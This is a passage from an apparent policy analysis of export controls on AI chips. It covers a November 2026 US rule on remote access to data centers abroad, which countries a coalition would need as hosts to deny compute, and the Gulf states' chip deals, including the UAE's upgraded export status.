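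If that changes, host states would gain leverage. In the imaginary host where outsiders could rent 500,000 H100-equivalents, American companies operate 48 percent of the chips. Suppose the operators of the other 52 percent, or 260,000, obey the coalition only because they want more American chips. While the threat of losing that supply works on all of them, the coalition does not need the host. If the operators of half these chips can buy adequate ones elsewhere and ignore the threat, outsiders keep 130,000, which is more than the 100,000 the coalition can tolerate. The host becomes a necessary member once the operators of about 38 percent of the non-American capacity can do without American supply.

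However, good Chinese chips would also make the host less useful for denial, because cutting off rentals in Southeast Asia would achieve much less if China had plenty of domestic chips. A host might then have more power to refuse the coalition's requests, but the coalition would care less about its answer.

For monitoring and verification, a coalition could no longer count chips from the sales records of a few American companies, and Fleet Intelligence would not cover a data center full of Huawei hardware. Verification would depend more on evidence from the site, such as customs records, inspections and perhaps power measurements, though Gargiulo and Kulp tested their method only on an NVIDIA chip. China would also be an important supplier state by then, so a coalition would need Beijing to join any threat to cut off a host's supply.

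## The United States rule of November 2026 on remote access

The United States can attach conditions to the use of American-designed chips in other countries as long as those chips are hard to replace. The November 2026 rule applies such conditions to rented computing power worldwide. No host state had to agree to the rule, so it tests the third premise, that a coalition needs the host's help to control how people use the chips.

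### The law before the rule

For nearly twenty years, BIS treated renting out a computer as a service, not an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies designed their compliance systems around that position.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which required suppliers to get a license to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5. That wording later caused trouble, because a chip that a Malaysian company buys to rent to a Chinese company could be "for" either of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)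 points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service, so Chinese companies appeared free to rent advanced chips that they could not buy.

Congress tried to close the gap by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access, as it already can exports, reexports and transfers, and let it issue licenses and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed the bill (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties. But the bill had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the matter on 18 November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

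BIS announced the new rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. BIS has to administer the rule, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

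### When a supplier or operator needs a license

The main provision, a new § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center in any foreign country if it knows that the data center provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The rule identifies restricted companies by the same headquarters test as in 2023. Group D:5 consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS decides on applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions apply.

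Several of these terms are broader than they look:

- "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. A supplier cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask an obvious question.
- Access can be indirect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data center whose customer is not itself restricted but trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to one.
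- Separate sites count as one if they are "linked data centers", meaning that a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites can be far apart.
- A foreign-made product that contains the chips gets no exemption for having only a small share of American content.

Restrictions on indirect access could affect companies with no obvious connection to China. In the earlier example, a start-up in Singapore rented two thousand H100s in Malaysia and sold a translation service to a German retailer. If it supplied its model to a Chinese retailer instead, the data center might need a license. It is less clear whether a license would be needed if the retailer used the service over the internet without receiving the model. In either case, the data center's operator would have trouble finding out about the Chinese retailer, because it knows its tenant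 but not necessarily the tenant's customers.

The rule also covers chips already in place. If an operator installs chips for a permitted customer and later rents them to a restricted one above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)". The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original shipment. Suppliers that ship without a license have to warn their customers about this requirement. American operators are not exempt, so Oracle would need a license to rent a large cluster in Johor to ByteDance, just as a Malaysian company would.

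The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States because, as National Law Review notes, chips installed there have not been exported, and an "in-country" transfer by definition takes place in a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act might close this gap, since it would let BIS regulate remote access as well as transfers.

### Checking the customer's customers

Under the rule, a company that sells chips to a data center has to know who the data center's customers are. The seller is expected to get information about the data center's "know your customer" checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, so that a Chinese company cannot escape the rule by setting up a foreign subsidiary.

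If the data center's operator does not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This solves part of BIS's information problem, because a foreign operator that would ignore a letter from the US government will probably answer a questionnaire from the company that sells it servers.

No license is needed if the data center provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that a system that also generates text, images, software or other content does not qualify.

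This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on recommendations. If ByteDance used its planned Malaysian cluster of 36,000 B200 chips only for recommendations, the cluster might not count towards the threshold. But ByteDance could use the same chips to train a language model the following week, and BIS would need a way to detect the change.

### The threshold in chips

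To convert the threshold into a number of chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip and round up. For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, so 758 chips are enough to exceed it. National Law Review gives approximate figures for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
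| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low. The 758 H100s would draw only about half a megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to pay attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half of what one customer could have bought each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule formally rescinds. Assuming, as before, that a developer gets 40 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed, a tenant just below the limit could perform about 4.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, roughly half the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

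INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is far above the limit. It has about 2,300 Blackwell chips, and if they are B200s, their aggregate TPP is

2,300 × 36,000 = 82,800,000

or nearly seven times the threshold. Even 2,300 H100s would be about three times the threshold. To avoid needing a license for INF Tech, the operator could give it access to at most 333 of the B200s, about a seventh of the cluster, and would have to find other customers for the rest. It could not rent the remainder to other Chinese companies, because WilmerHale describes the total as the access that all covered companies receive at the site or across linked sites.

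A tenant could get around the threshold by renting in several places. Seven unconnected data centers could each provide 333 B200s, for a total of 2,331, without any of them needing a license. This would be nearly useless for training one large model, because the chips would be too far apart and any fast connection between the sites would probably make them "linked". It could work for answering users' requests, but if the tenant automatically sent each request to the least busy site, BIS might count the sites as linked because that is workload balancing. The operators might not know about one another.

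The threshold would limit the total amount of such renting even if BIS counted each site separately. A hundred unconnected data centers could lawfully provide restricted companies with at most 75,700 H100s' worth of computing power, about 6 percent of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese labs rent. If the rule works as intended, very little of the current renting can continue without a license.

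### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so an operator whose application is still pending could face restrictions that it may be unable to avoid by itself.

If Aivres sold the Jakarta racks today, it would need a license to ship them, because it would know, or find out from the operator, that INF Tech would use them. As the chips are already in Jakarta, the operator has to decide before the deadline whether to apply for a license, drop INF Tech, or carry on and accept the risk. A five- to seven-year contract makes this decision harder, though some contracts may have a clause like Datasection's that lets the operator withdraw when American rules change.

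### The license requirement for five countries

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face a separate requirement. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there, so a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any of these countries or to transfer them within one, whatever their purpose or quantity. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement.

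The exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on its deliveries. According to Greenberg Traurig, the reports must list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Katten puts the reporting duty on the American recipient, but the other law firms say it falls on the supplier.

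A supplier may have to satisfy one requirement, both or neither. The table applies them to new chips for a data center in Johor, where the tenants want more than the threshold amount:

| Operator | Tenant | License because the chips go to Malaysia? | License because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | German | No, but monthly reports | No |
| American | Chinese | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
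| Singaporean | German | Yes | No |
| Singaporean | Chinese | Yes | Yes |

A Singaporean operator with no Chinese tenants still has to wait for a license, while its American competitor does not. If this persists, American companies will probably run a growing share of the computing power in all five countries. In the earlier test, that would raise s, the share of computing power that other members can cut off without the host. Over time, the exemption may therefore reduce the coalition's need for these hosts when it wants to deny access to computing power.

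When BIS reviews applications for the five countries, it considers how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances of getting chips thus depend partly on the Malaysian government. This gives the company a reason to lobby its ministers for stricter enforcement, and they may find the company more persuasive than an American official.

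The rule also threatens governments directly. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists several consequences that it would consider:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new license requirements for chips going there;
- a lower status for the country in the American export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

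The import restrictions are the most surprising item, because they could hurt a host's furniture makers or palm oil growers over something that happened in a data center. That might get the attention of ministers who care little about AI. But the rule's summary does not define toleration. A government might refuse to investigate, investigate and find nothing, or lack a law to prosecute under, and these cases would look much the same to US officials.

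### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's legal position gets weaker as the rule covers activity further removed from a shipment. It is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data center that it knows will serve restricted companies. BIS has long used end-use controls, and the new one seems to be an ordinary extension of them.

BIS's authority over a change of tenant is more doubtful, because the chips stay in the same rack and belong to the same company. BIS can reply that its regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item, so the item need not move. WilmerHale still thinks the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, since it regulates a service that one foreign company provides to another. Legal 500 is more cautious, finding that the rule considerably narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

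The provision for existing rentals has the least legal support. If a data center has served the same Chinese tenant since 2025 and buys no new chips, no shipment or change of use has occurred since the rule took effect. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the required license would lift. However, the stated penalty is a restriction on future exports, which BIS has ample power to impose, so an operator could win the legal argument and still be unable to get more chips.

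BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens the case that it already has this power. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and Congress described the bill as an expansion of the agency's authority. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, because an agency may ask for explicit power to avoid lawsuits over power it believes it already has. Passing the bill would largely settle the question for future rentals. If it lapsed, opponents would probably argue that Congress had considered giving BIS this power and had not done so.

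### Whether earlier rentals were already unlawful

In the rule's preamble, BIS maintains that the October 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments that go to a restricted company. On this reading, a shipment was also "for" such a company if the company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke the requirement to report themselves.

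Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about earlier data centers "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them. The objection is understandable because BIS had told companies for years that providing computing capacity was not an export. Lawyers reportedly considered the INF Tech deal completely legal, and Crowell & Moring still described the old position as current in January 2026. A company facing a penalty would presumably argue that it had no fair warning.

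BIS's reading can be defended, though. The 2009 opinion concerned the service of renting out a computer, while the 2023 control concerns the shipment of the chips. Both could apply to the same data center. The rental would not be an export, but shipping the chips would need a license if the seller sent them on behalf of a Chinese tenant. This argument is strongest when a tenant signed up before the operator bought the hardware, as INF Tech reportedly did. It is much weaker when an operator bought chips for general use and a Chinese customer later rented most of them.

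Tencent was reportedly the Osaka data center's only customer, which would put its share well above 50 percent, so on BIS's reading the shipment of 5,000 B200s in August 2025 would have needed a license. Datasection says that the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. If that is right, BIS would have trouble treating the same transaction as a violation. In the summer of 2026, NVIDIA reportedly demanded that cloud companies get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese customers. That threshold is close to BIS's 50 percent test, and NVIDIA may have expected BIS's reading, though its condition applied to a company's business and BIS's test applies to the use of a data center.

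The claim about past rentals could be useful to BIS even if BIS never wins a case with it. Companies that worry about penalties may disclose old rentals, drop Chinese tenants early or agree to closer supervision. But the claim could also discourage disclosure, because an operator that applies for a license to continue a rental has to tell BIS about it and may be admitting to an earlier violation by doing so.

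### Enforcing the rule abroad

BIS will learn about rentals mainly from companies, through license applications, suppliers' customer checks, monthly reports and voluntary disclosures. Most of this information arrives when somebody wants to buy or sell chips. This reporting should therefore work well for fast-growing operators, which have to answer questions before each new shipment.

Suppose that a locally owned operator in Thailand has 5,000 H100s, wants no more, and rents 3,000 of them to a Chinese company through a Thai front company. The rental is nearly four times the threshold. But no supplier is making a new sale to the operator, so none has much reason to ask about its tenants, and the operator is not going to report itself. BIS might hear about the rental from a former employee or a competitor. It could then put the operator on the Entity List, which would cut off the operator's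 supply of American parts, but the chips would keep working until enough of them broke.

The Thai police could intervene only if the rental violated Thai law. The November rule is American law, and a Thai company that ignores it has not necessarily committed an offence in Thailand. A host government that wants to help enforce the rule might first have to pass its own law, which takes time and gives local operators a chance to object.

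BIS can also notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for particular items, people or destinations. This lets BIS act on a suspicion without changing the rule, but BIS must first suspect the right company.

Much will therefore depend on how suppliers interpret "linked" and "significant", which they have to do for themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging with industry less. Suppliers that cannot get clear answers may refuse doubtful customers, and some have reportedly already stopped selling to any cloud company with a Chinese tenant. Such overcompliance helps with denial, but it also penalizes cloud companies for rentals below the threshold, which the rule permits, and may give host governments a grievance.

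### Replacing the host or demanding its help

The rule bypasses host governments for most of its purposes. It puts duties directly on suppliers and operators, who must comply even if the host objects. This counts against the third premise for denial, at least where operators are American or need a steady supply of American chips.

The United States still needs host governments to cooperate. If BIS could control every rental through suppliers and operators, it would have little reason to consider a host's enforcement record or to threaten governments that tolerate evasion. These provisions suggest that Washington expects some operators to ignore the rule and wants the host's police and customs officers to deal with them. One could also read the threats as a warning mainly for an American audience, since they require no sacrifice until somebody carries them out.

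The United States is trying to get this help through pressure and the promise of easier licensing, without giving the hosts any say in the rule. Whether that works will vary by country. Import restrictions would be a serious threat to a host that sells a lot to the United States and has little that Washington needs. They would be much less credible against Japan, which could respond by cooperating less on chipmaking equipment. Help given under pressure is also hard to check. A host could pass strict laws, prosecute one small company and leave the large data centers alone, and BIS would need inside information to tell this from honest enforcement.

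The rule provides only part of the monitoring a coalition would want. BIS gets information about tenants connected to the restricted countries, but the tenant-based requirement would not apply to an American or French developer training a very large model in Malaysia. The United States could change this fairly easily by making suppliers ask about every large training run, whoever the tenant is. The rule does little for verification, because the information goes to an American agency and a rival government would still want its own inspectors on site.

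It should become clearer after 17 February 2027 how far the rule can replace host states in denying access. The most useful evidence will come from locally owned operators that have large Chinese tenants and no plans to expand. If most of them drop those tenants without orders from their own governments, the coalition probably needs fewer hosts than the earlier calculations suggested.

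## The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates came under the November 2026 rule with its own terms, because it had spent several years negotiating for chips. It is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies located between Europe and Asia, with large oil revenues and a government that can push through a power station and a data center together. It should be the host state most able to turn the chips on its territory into influence over the rules.

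### What each side offered

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national-security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. Biden administration officials distrusted G42 because of its links with China. The company said in early 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese firms and was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April.

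The larger deal came in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity for AI data centers, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. A week later, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus that OpenAI and Oracle would run. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

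In return, the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as the Emirati ones. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) calls the AI partnership a "$1.4-trillion initiative", but the pledge also covers energy and manufacturing. The pledge comes to $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the Emirates' annual economic output, so it is probably best to treat the number as an ambition.

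Chip deliveries lagged well behind the announcements. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 for its own Emirati data centers. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, a version of the B300. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that "the first batch" had reached the country, almost exactly a year after the campus ceremony. Two months later the United States raised the Emirates' export status.

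### How much of it exists

News reports often run these stages together. They differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 5-gigawatt campus, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster | May 2025 |
| Reported import allowance | 500,000 chips a year | May 2025 |
| Licensed to Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 of the older A100 chips | September 2025 |
| Licensed to G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | November 2025 |
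| Delivered | A "first batch" of undisclosed size | May 2026 |
| Operating on the campus | None yet; the first 200 megawatts were due "very soon" | May 2026 |

Before the campus opened, Microsoft already had chips in the Emirates equivalent to about 21,500 A100s, or only about 6,800 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). By the same measure, Microsoft's new licenses add the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s and G42's license about 119,000.

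A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 135 kilowatts, or a little under 2 kilowatts per chip. G42's 35,000 chips would therefore use about 65 megawatts, a third of the first 200 megawatts on the campus. The 500,000 chips reportedly allowed each year would use nearly a gigawatt. At that rate, filling the campus would take about five years if every chip went there and none wore out.

The licensed amounts have mattered less since July 2026, because the companies that were going to use most of the chips no longer need a license. Their main limits now are how many chips NVIDIA will sell them and how quickly G42 can provide buildings and power.

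### The status change of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates out of country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and into A:5, the group for close partners. According to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*, it was the first Arab country to reach that status.

Some press coverage described the result as free access to chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects this: the change gives the Emirates more exceptions to licensing and leaves the underlying requirements in place. For AI chips, the Emirates are in fact an oddity within their new group. BIS had been enforcing its license requirement only for shipments to the D groups and to companies based in China and similar countries, so an ordinary A:5 country did not need licenses. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced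 Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the requirement for the Emirates and then exempts a list of approved recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not count.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
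- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS intends to look favorably on license applications involving it. Anyone else, including an American company such as CoreWeave, has to apply for a license or ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a request to join.

BIS expected all these changes, which also cover satellites and military goods, to eliminate about 50 license applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. Industry analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the chip access could be worth billions. Both estimates could be right, since one application may cover tens of thousands of chips and take months, and a company building a data center loses money while it waits.

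G42's access is limited to 270 days. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* explains that G42 and Core42 can keep their status by becoming "U.S. companies" or by applying to BIS. The rule does not specify how a company becomes American. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42. But a coalition would care about who controls the company, and majority ownership would not necessarily settle that.

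If BIS gives no further notice, the authorization expires. G42 would keep the chips it had already received, so it has good reason to buy as many as it can before April.

### Emirati buyers under the November rule

Holland & Knight list the Emirati license requirement among the new ones in the November 2026 rule, but the July rule already contained it. They probably list it as new because BIS had to write it separately in November. The July rule relied on a worldwide license requirement, which BIS was enforcing only in part, and the November rule abolished that worldwide requirement. Greenberg Traurig confirm that the Emirates keep the treatment they received in July.

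The rule's limit on remote access applies in full. BIS stated in July that being on the approved list does not override end-use controls, and the new limit is an end-use control. G42, Microsoft or Oracle would therefore need a license to rent Chinese companies more than 222 B300s in an Emirati data center. If G42 installed all 35,000 chips from its 2025 license in one place, 222 would be about 0.6 percent of them.

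The July rule requires the "ultimate consignee and all end users" of the chips to be on the approved list. Those terms normally refer to whoever receives and uses the goods, and a cloud tenant receives none. Microsoft could also hardly run a public cloud in Abu Dhabi if every customer had to be on a list of about a dozen names. The July rule therefore probably allows an approved operator to rent to an unapproved tenant. The November rule fills this gap by restricting the tenants that most concern the US government.

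### The safeguards

The most important safeguard is probably the choice of operator. The Stargate cluster is on Emirati territory and G42 builds the data center, but American companies run the machines and supply the chips. An American court can punish OpenAI or Oracle without Emirati help. G42's own clusters will lack this protection unless the company becomes American.

The governments also agreed in May 2025 to limit who could use the campus. They reserved its computing power for the largest American cloud companies and for "approved cloud service providers", and promised to work together to strengthen customer checks. The limit applies to the companies that rent out computing power and is less specific about their tenants or the tenants' customers.

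G42's chips are also subject to a set of controls called the Regulated Technology Environment. Khaleej Times describes it as a "gold standard" for the responsible use of the chips and reports that the safeguards operate under joint oversight with the United States. An outsider cannot tell from either description whether the controls include unannounced inspections, how the operator separates its tenants, or who reviews the logs.

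BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities. The United States would not have an official there if it dealt only with chip companies. But the officer needs the host government's permission to be in the country and usually needs its help to enter a building.

The list of approved recipients, the expiry date of G42's approval and the application procedure are public, as are the general promises of May 2025. But American law generally keeps the conditions of individual licenses confidential, and the governments have not published detailed technical rules for the Regulated Technology Environment they announced. The 500,000-chip allowance is known only from press reports. Outsiders can therefore check who may receive chips in the Emirates but have little means of checking how the recipients use them, which is a weak basis for convincing a rival government.

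### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia got almost the same deal as the Emirates in 2025 and a much worse one in 2026. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the country's main AI company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave Humain the same allowance as G42, the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, with security and reporting conditions. Humain's first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, are each planned to start at about 100 megawatts, and the company agreed with xAI to develop a 500-megawatt data center. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the country's pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

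The July 2026 rule did not change Saudi Arabia's status. It is still in group D:4, so the license requirement applies to everybody who wants to install advanced chips there:

| Recipient | In the Emirates | In Saudi Arabia or Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft or another listed American company | No license | License |
| An American company not on the list | License or approval | License |
| The national AI company | No license for G42 until 6 April 2027 | License |
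| A government ministry | No license | License |

An American cloud company can therefore expand faster in Abu Dhabi than in Riyadh, even if Saudi land and electricity are just as cheap. Over several years, this could shift a lot of computing power from Saudi Arabia to the UAE. The difference also gives the United States a reward to offer Saudi Arabia later.

Qatar started later, when its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025 and announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. No Qatari company was part of the November 2025 approvals. Qatar and the Emirates have both joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, but membership has not given Qatar the same export status as the Emirates.

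The three governments have mostly negotiated separately. This suits Washington, because if one host holds out for better terms, the chips go to its neighbour. The earlier example with three interchangeable hosts showed that they would have much more power if they bargained as a group.

### Strikes on data centers

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, according to Amazon, and another strike close to one of its data centers in Bahrain damaged infrastructure there. The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Customers across the region had outages, and Amazon advised them to back up their data and move their work elsewhere.

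Cloud companies expect individual buildings to fail. Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that a service can continue if one goes down, but the strikes disabled much of two zones at once. A bank can prepare for this by keeping a copy of its systems in Europe. A developer training a model on one large cluster can save the weights elsewhere every few hours and lose little work, but it still needs tens of thousands of connected chips to resume.

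The Stargate cluster is a more tempting target than an ordinary cloud site. A strike could disable it without hitting the chips by destroying its transformers or cooling equipment, which are large, stand outdoors and can take many months to replace.

A strike could also destroy evidence. If an operator reported after a fire that 3,000 chips were beyond repair, inspectors would have to examine the wreckage to check that the operator had not sold any of them, and they might not be able to enter during a war.

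The attacks do not seem to have deterred the builders. The first chips for the campus arrived within about ten weeks of the strikes, and Al Otaiba said more were on the way. Companies may have concluded that air defences were good enough after the Emirates intercepted hundreds of missiles, or they may have already spent too much to leave. Insurers and lenders could judge the risk to the remaining 4 gigawatts differently.

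### Where the Emirati leverage came from

The war helped the Emirates get better terms, but they had already gained access to chips through the May 2025 framework and the licenses of that autumn. Emirati officials had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration. According to the Wall Street Journal, they went to the White House again after the war began and found officials more receptive. They argued that India's trade benefits had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016, a status the Emirates received in 2024.

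By then the Emirates had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. They had first lobbied against the war, but joined it after Iranian drones hit them. An American official told the Journal that their actions had shown them to be a reliable ally. The July rule mentions their "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign. So their military support very likely decided the upgrade, or at least its timing.

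Money best explains the earlier stages. American AI companies needed enormous amounts of capital in 2025, and the Emirates had it. The pledge also gave the Trump administration a very large figure to announce. But Saudi Arabia promised almost as much and remains in D:4, which suggests that capital gets a host its first licenses but that removing the licensing requirement takes something else.

Electricity seems to have mattered less than people often assume. Data centers take almost as long to build in the Emirates as in the United States, so speed alone is a poor reason to build there. The Emirates' advantage is several gigawatts in one place, from gas, solar and nuclear plants, and only one government to deal with. The July rule promises access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", which suggests that Washington considers Gulf capacity an addition to its own rather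 than a necessity.

The option of buying from China probably gave the Gulf states leverage at first, because American officials who feared that Huawei would equip the Gulf had a reason to let NVIDIA do it. The Emirates have since publicly given up most of this leverage. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said in May 2026. "We are not diversifying away." It would be hard for him to threaten to buy Chinese chips in the same year, and China has few good ones to spare. A country that fills its data centers with NVIDIA hardware also becomes more dependent on NVIDIA for parts and software.

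Al Otaiba compared the new partnership with OPEC, which the Emirates had just left after nearly 60 years, and said that "the new club is built on AI". But OPEC was a club of producers that bargained with their customers, and in the AI partnership the Emirates are the customer. Most of their leverage came from things other than the data centers, such as their offer of $1.4 trillion and their bombing of Iran, which other hosts such as Malaysia will find hard to copy.

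### Objections to the Emirati deal

Critics worry first about diversion. The Emirates are a trading hub, and the July rule acknowledges that smuggling networks might exploit the country's ports and its new status. Akin Gump points out that buyers and middlemen do not have to be on the approved list as long as the final recipient and all end users are. A trading company that BIS has never examined could therefore handle chips on their way to an approved data center.

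The Commerce Department replied by citing the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* reports that Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, called the decision a recognition of his country's export-control system. Someone could smuggle a few servers bound for the campus, but emptying a data center that Oracle runs would be very hard to hide. The more realistic danger is theft over the network, for example of model weights. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a great partner against Iran did not mean the Emirates had shown they could "keep a data center secure", and neither government's reply really addresses that concern.

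The second objection concerns the Trump family. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family had recently started. In a financial disclosure released in June 2026, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a House hearing in July that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

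The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told the hearing that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or World Liberty executives, and called the upgrade one of the administration's most significant achievements. His denial covers only his own conversations, and Emirati officials had lobbied the White House directly. Still, the timing and the payments do not prove that anybody traded chips for money, and the Emirates' part in the war gave Washington a separate reason to reward them. If the investment did influence the decision, the Emirati case is even weaker evidence of what hosts in general can demand.

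The third objection is that the deal gives a great deal of computing power to a government that its citizens cannot vote out, and which could use AI for surveillance at home or for its own military. The July rule makes this easier by letting the armed forces and every other government agency buy chips without a license. State-owned companies are excluded from this exemption, but the rule separately approves G42, which the national-security adviser controls. The governments' usual replies, about trust and preventing diversion, do not address this objection, because the Emirati state would be using the chips with permission. A better reply is that American companies will operate much of the capacity and can refuse certain customers. This safeguard covers the Stargate cluster but not a server room in the defence ministry.

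### Whether a coalition would need the Emirates

The earlier test can be applied to the reported allowance by assuming that the Emirates receive 500,000 B200s in one year, equivalent by TPP to about 1.14 million H100s, and that outsiders could rent all of them. This extreme assumption makes the host look as important as possible. American companies would have 80 percent of the chips and would drop the outsiders if Washington told them to. Outsiders could still rent G42's 20 percent, about 227,000 H100-equivalents. If the coalition tolerated outsiders renting at most 100,000, it would need the Emirates' agreement.

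The coalition would not need the United Arab Emirates as a member if G42 also obeyed Washington. G42 very probably would obey at present, because it wants its approval renewed in April 2027 and has planned its whole business around American chips. If it became an American company, Washington could give it orders directly. The main risk to this arrangement is a serious quarrel between the two governments, in which Abu Dhabi might take over the machines or forbid G42 to comply. The coalition would then have to wait for the chips to age.

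The United States can get most of what it wants from the Emirates on denial through companies and conditions of sale, and that is roughly what it has done. The Emirates obtained chips and a place in group A:5, but BIS still decides who is on the approved list. BIS wrote the July rule without having to ask for public comment, and it could withdraw these privileges the same way.

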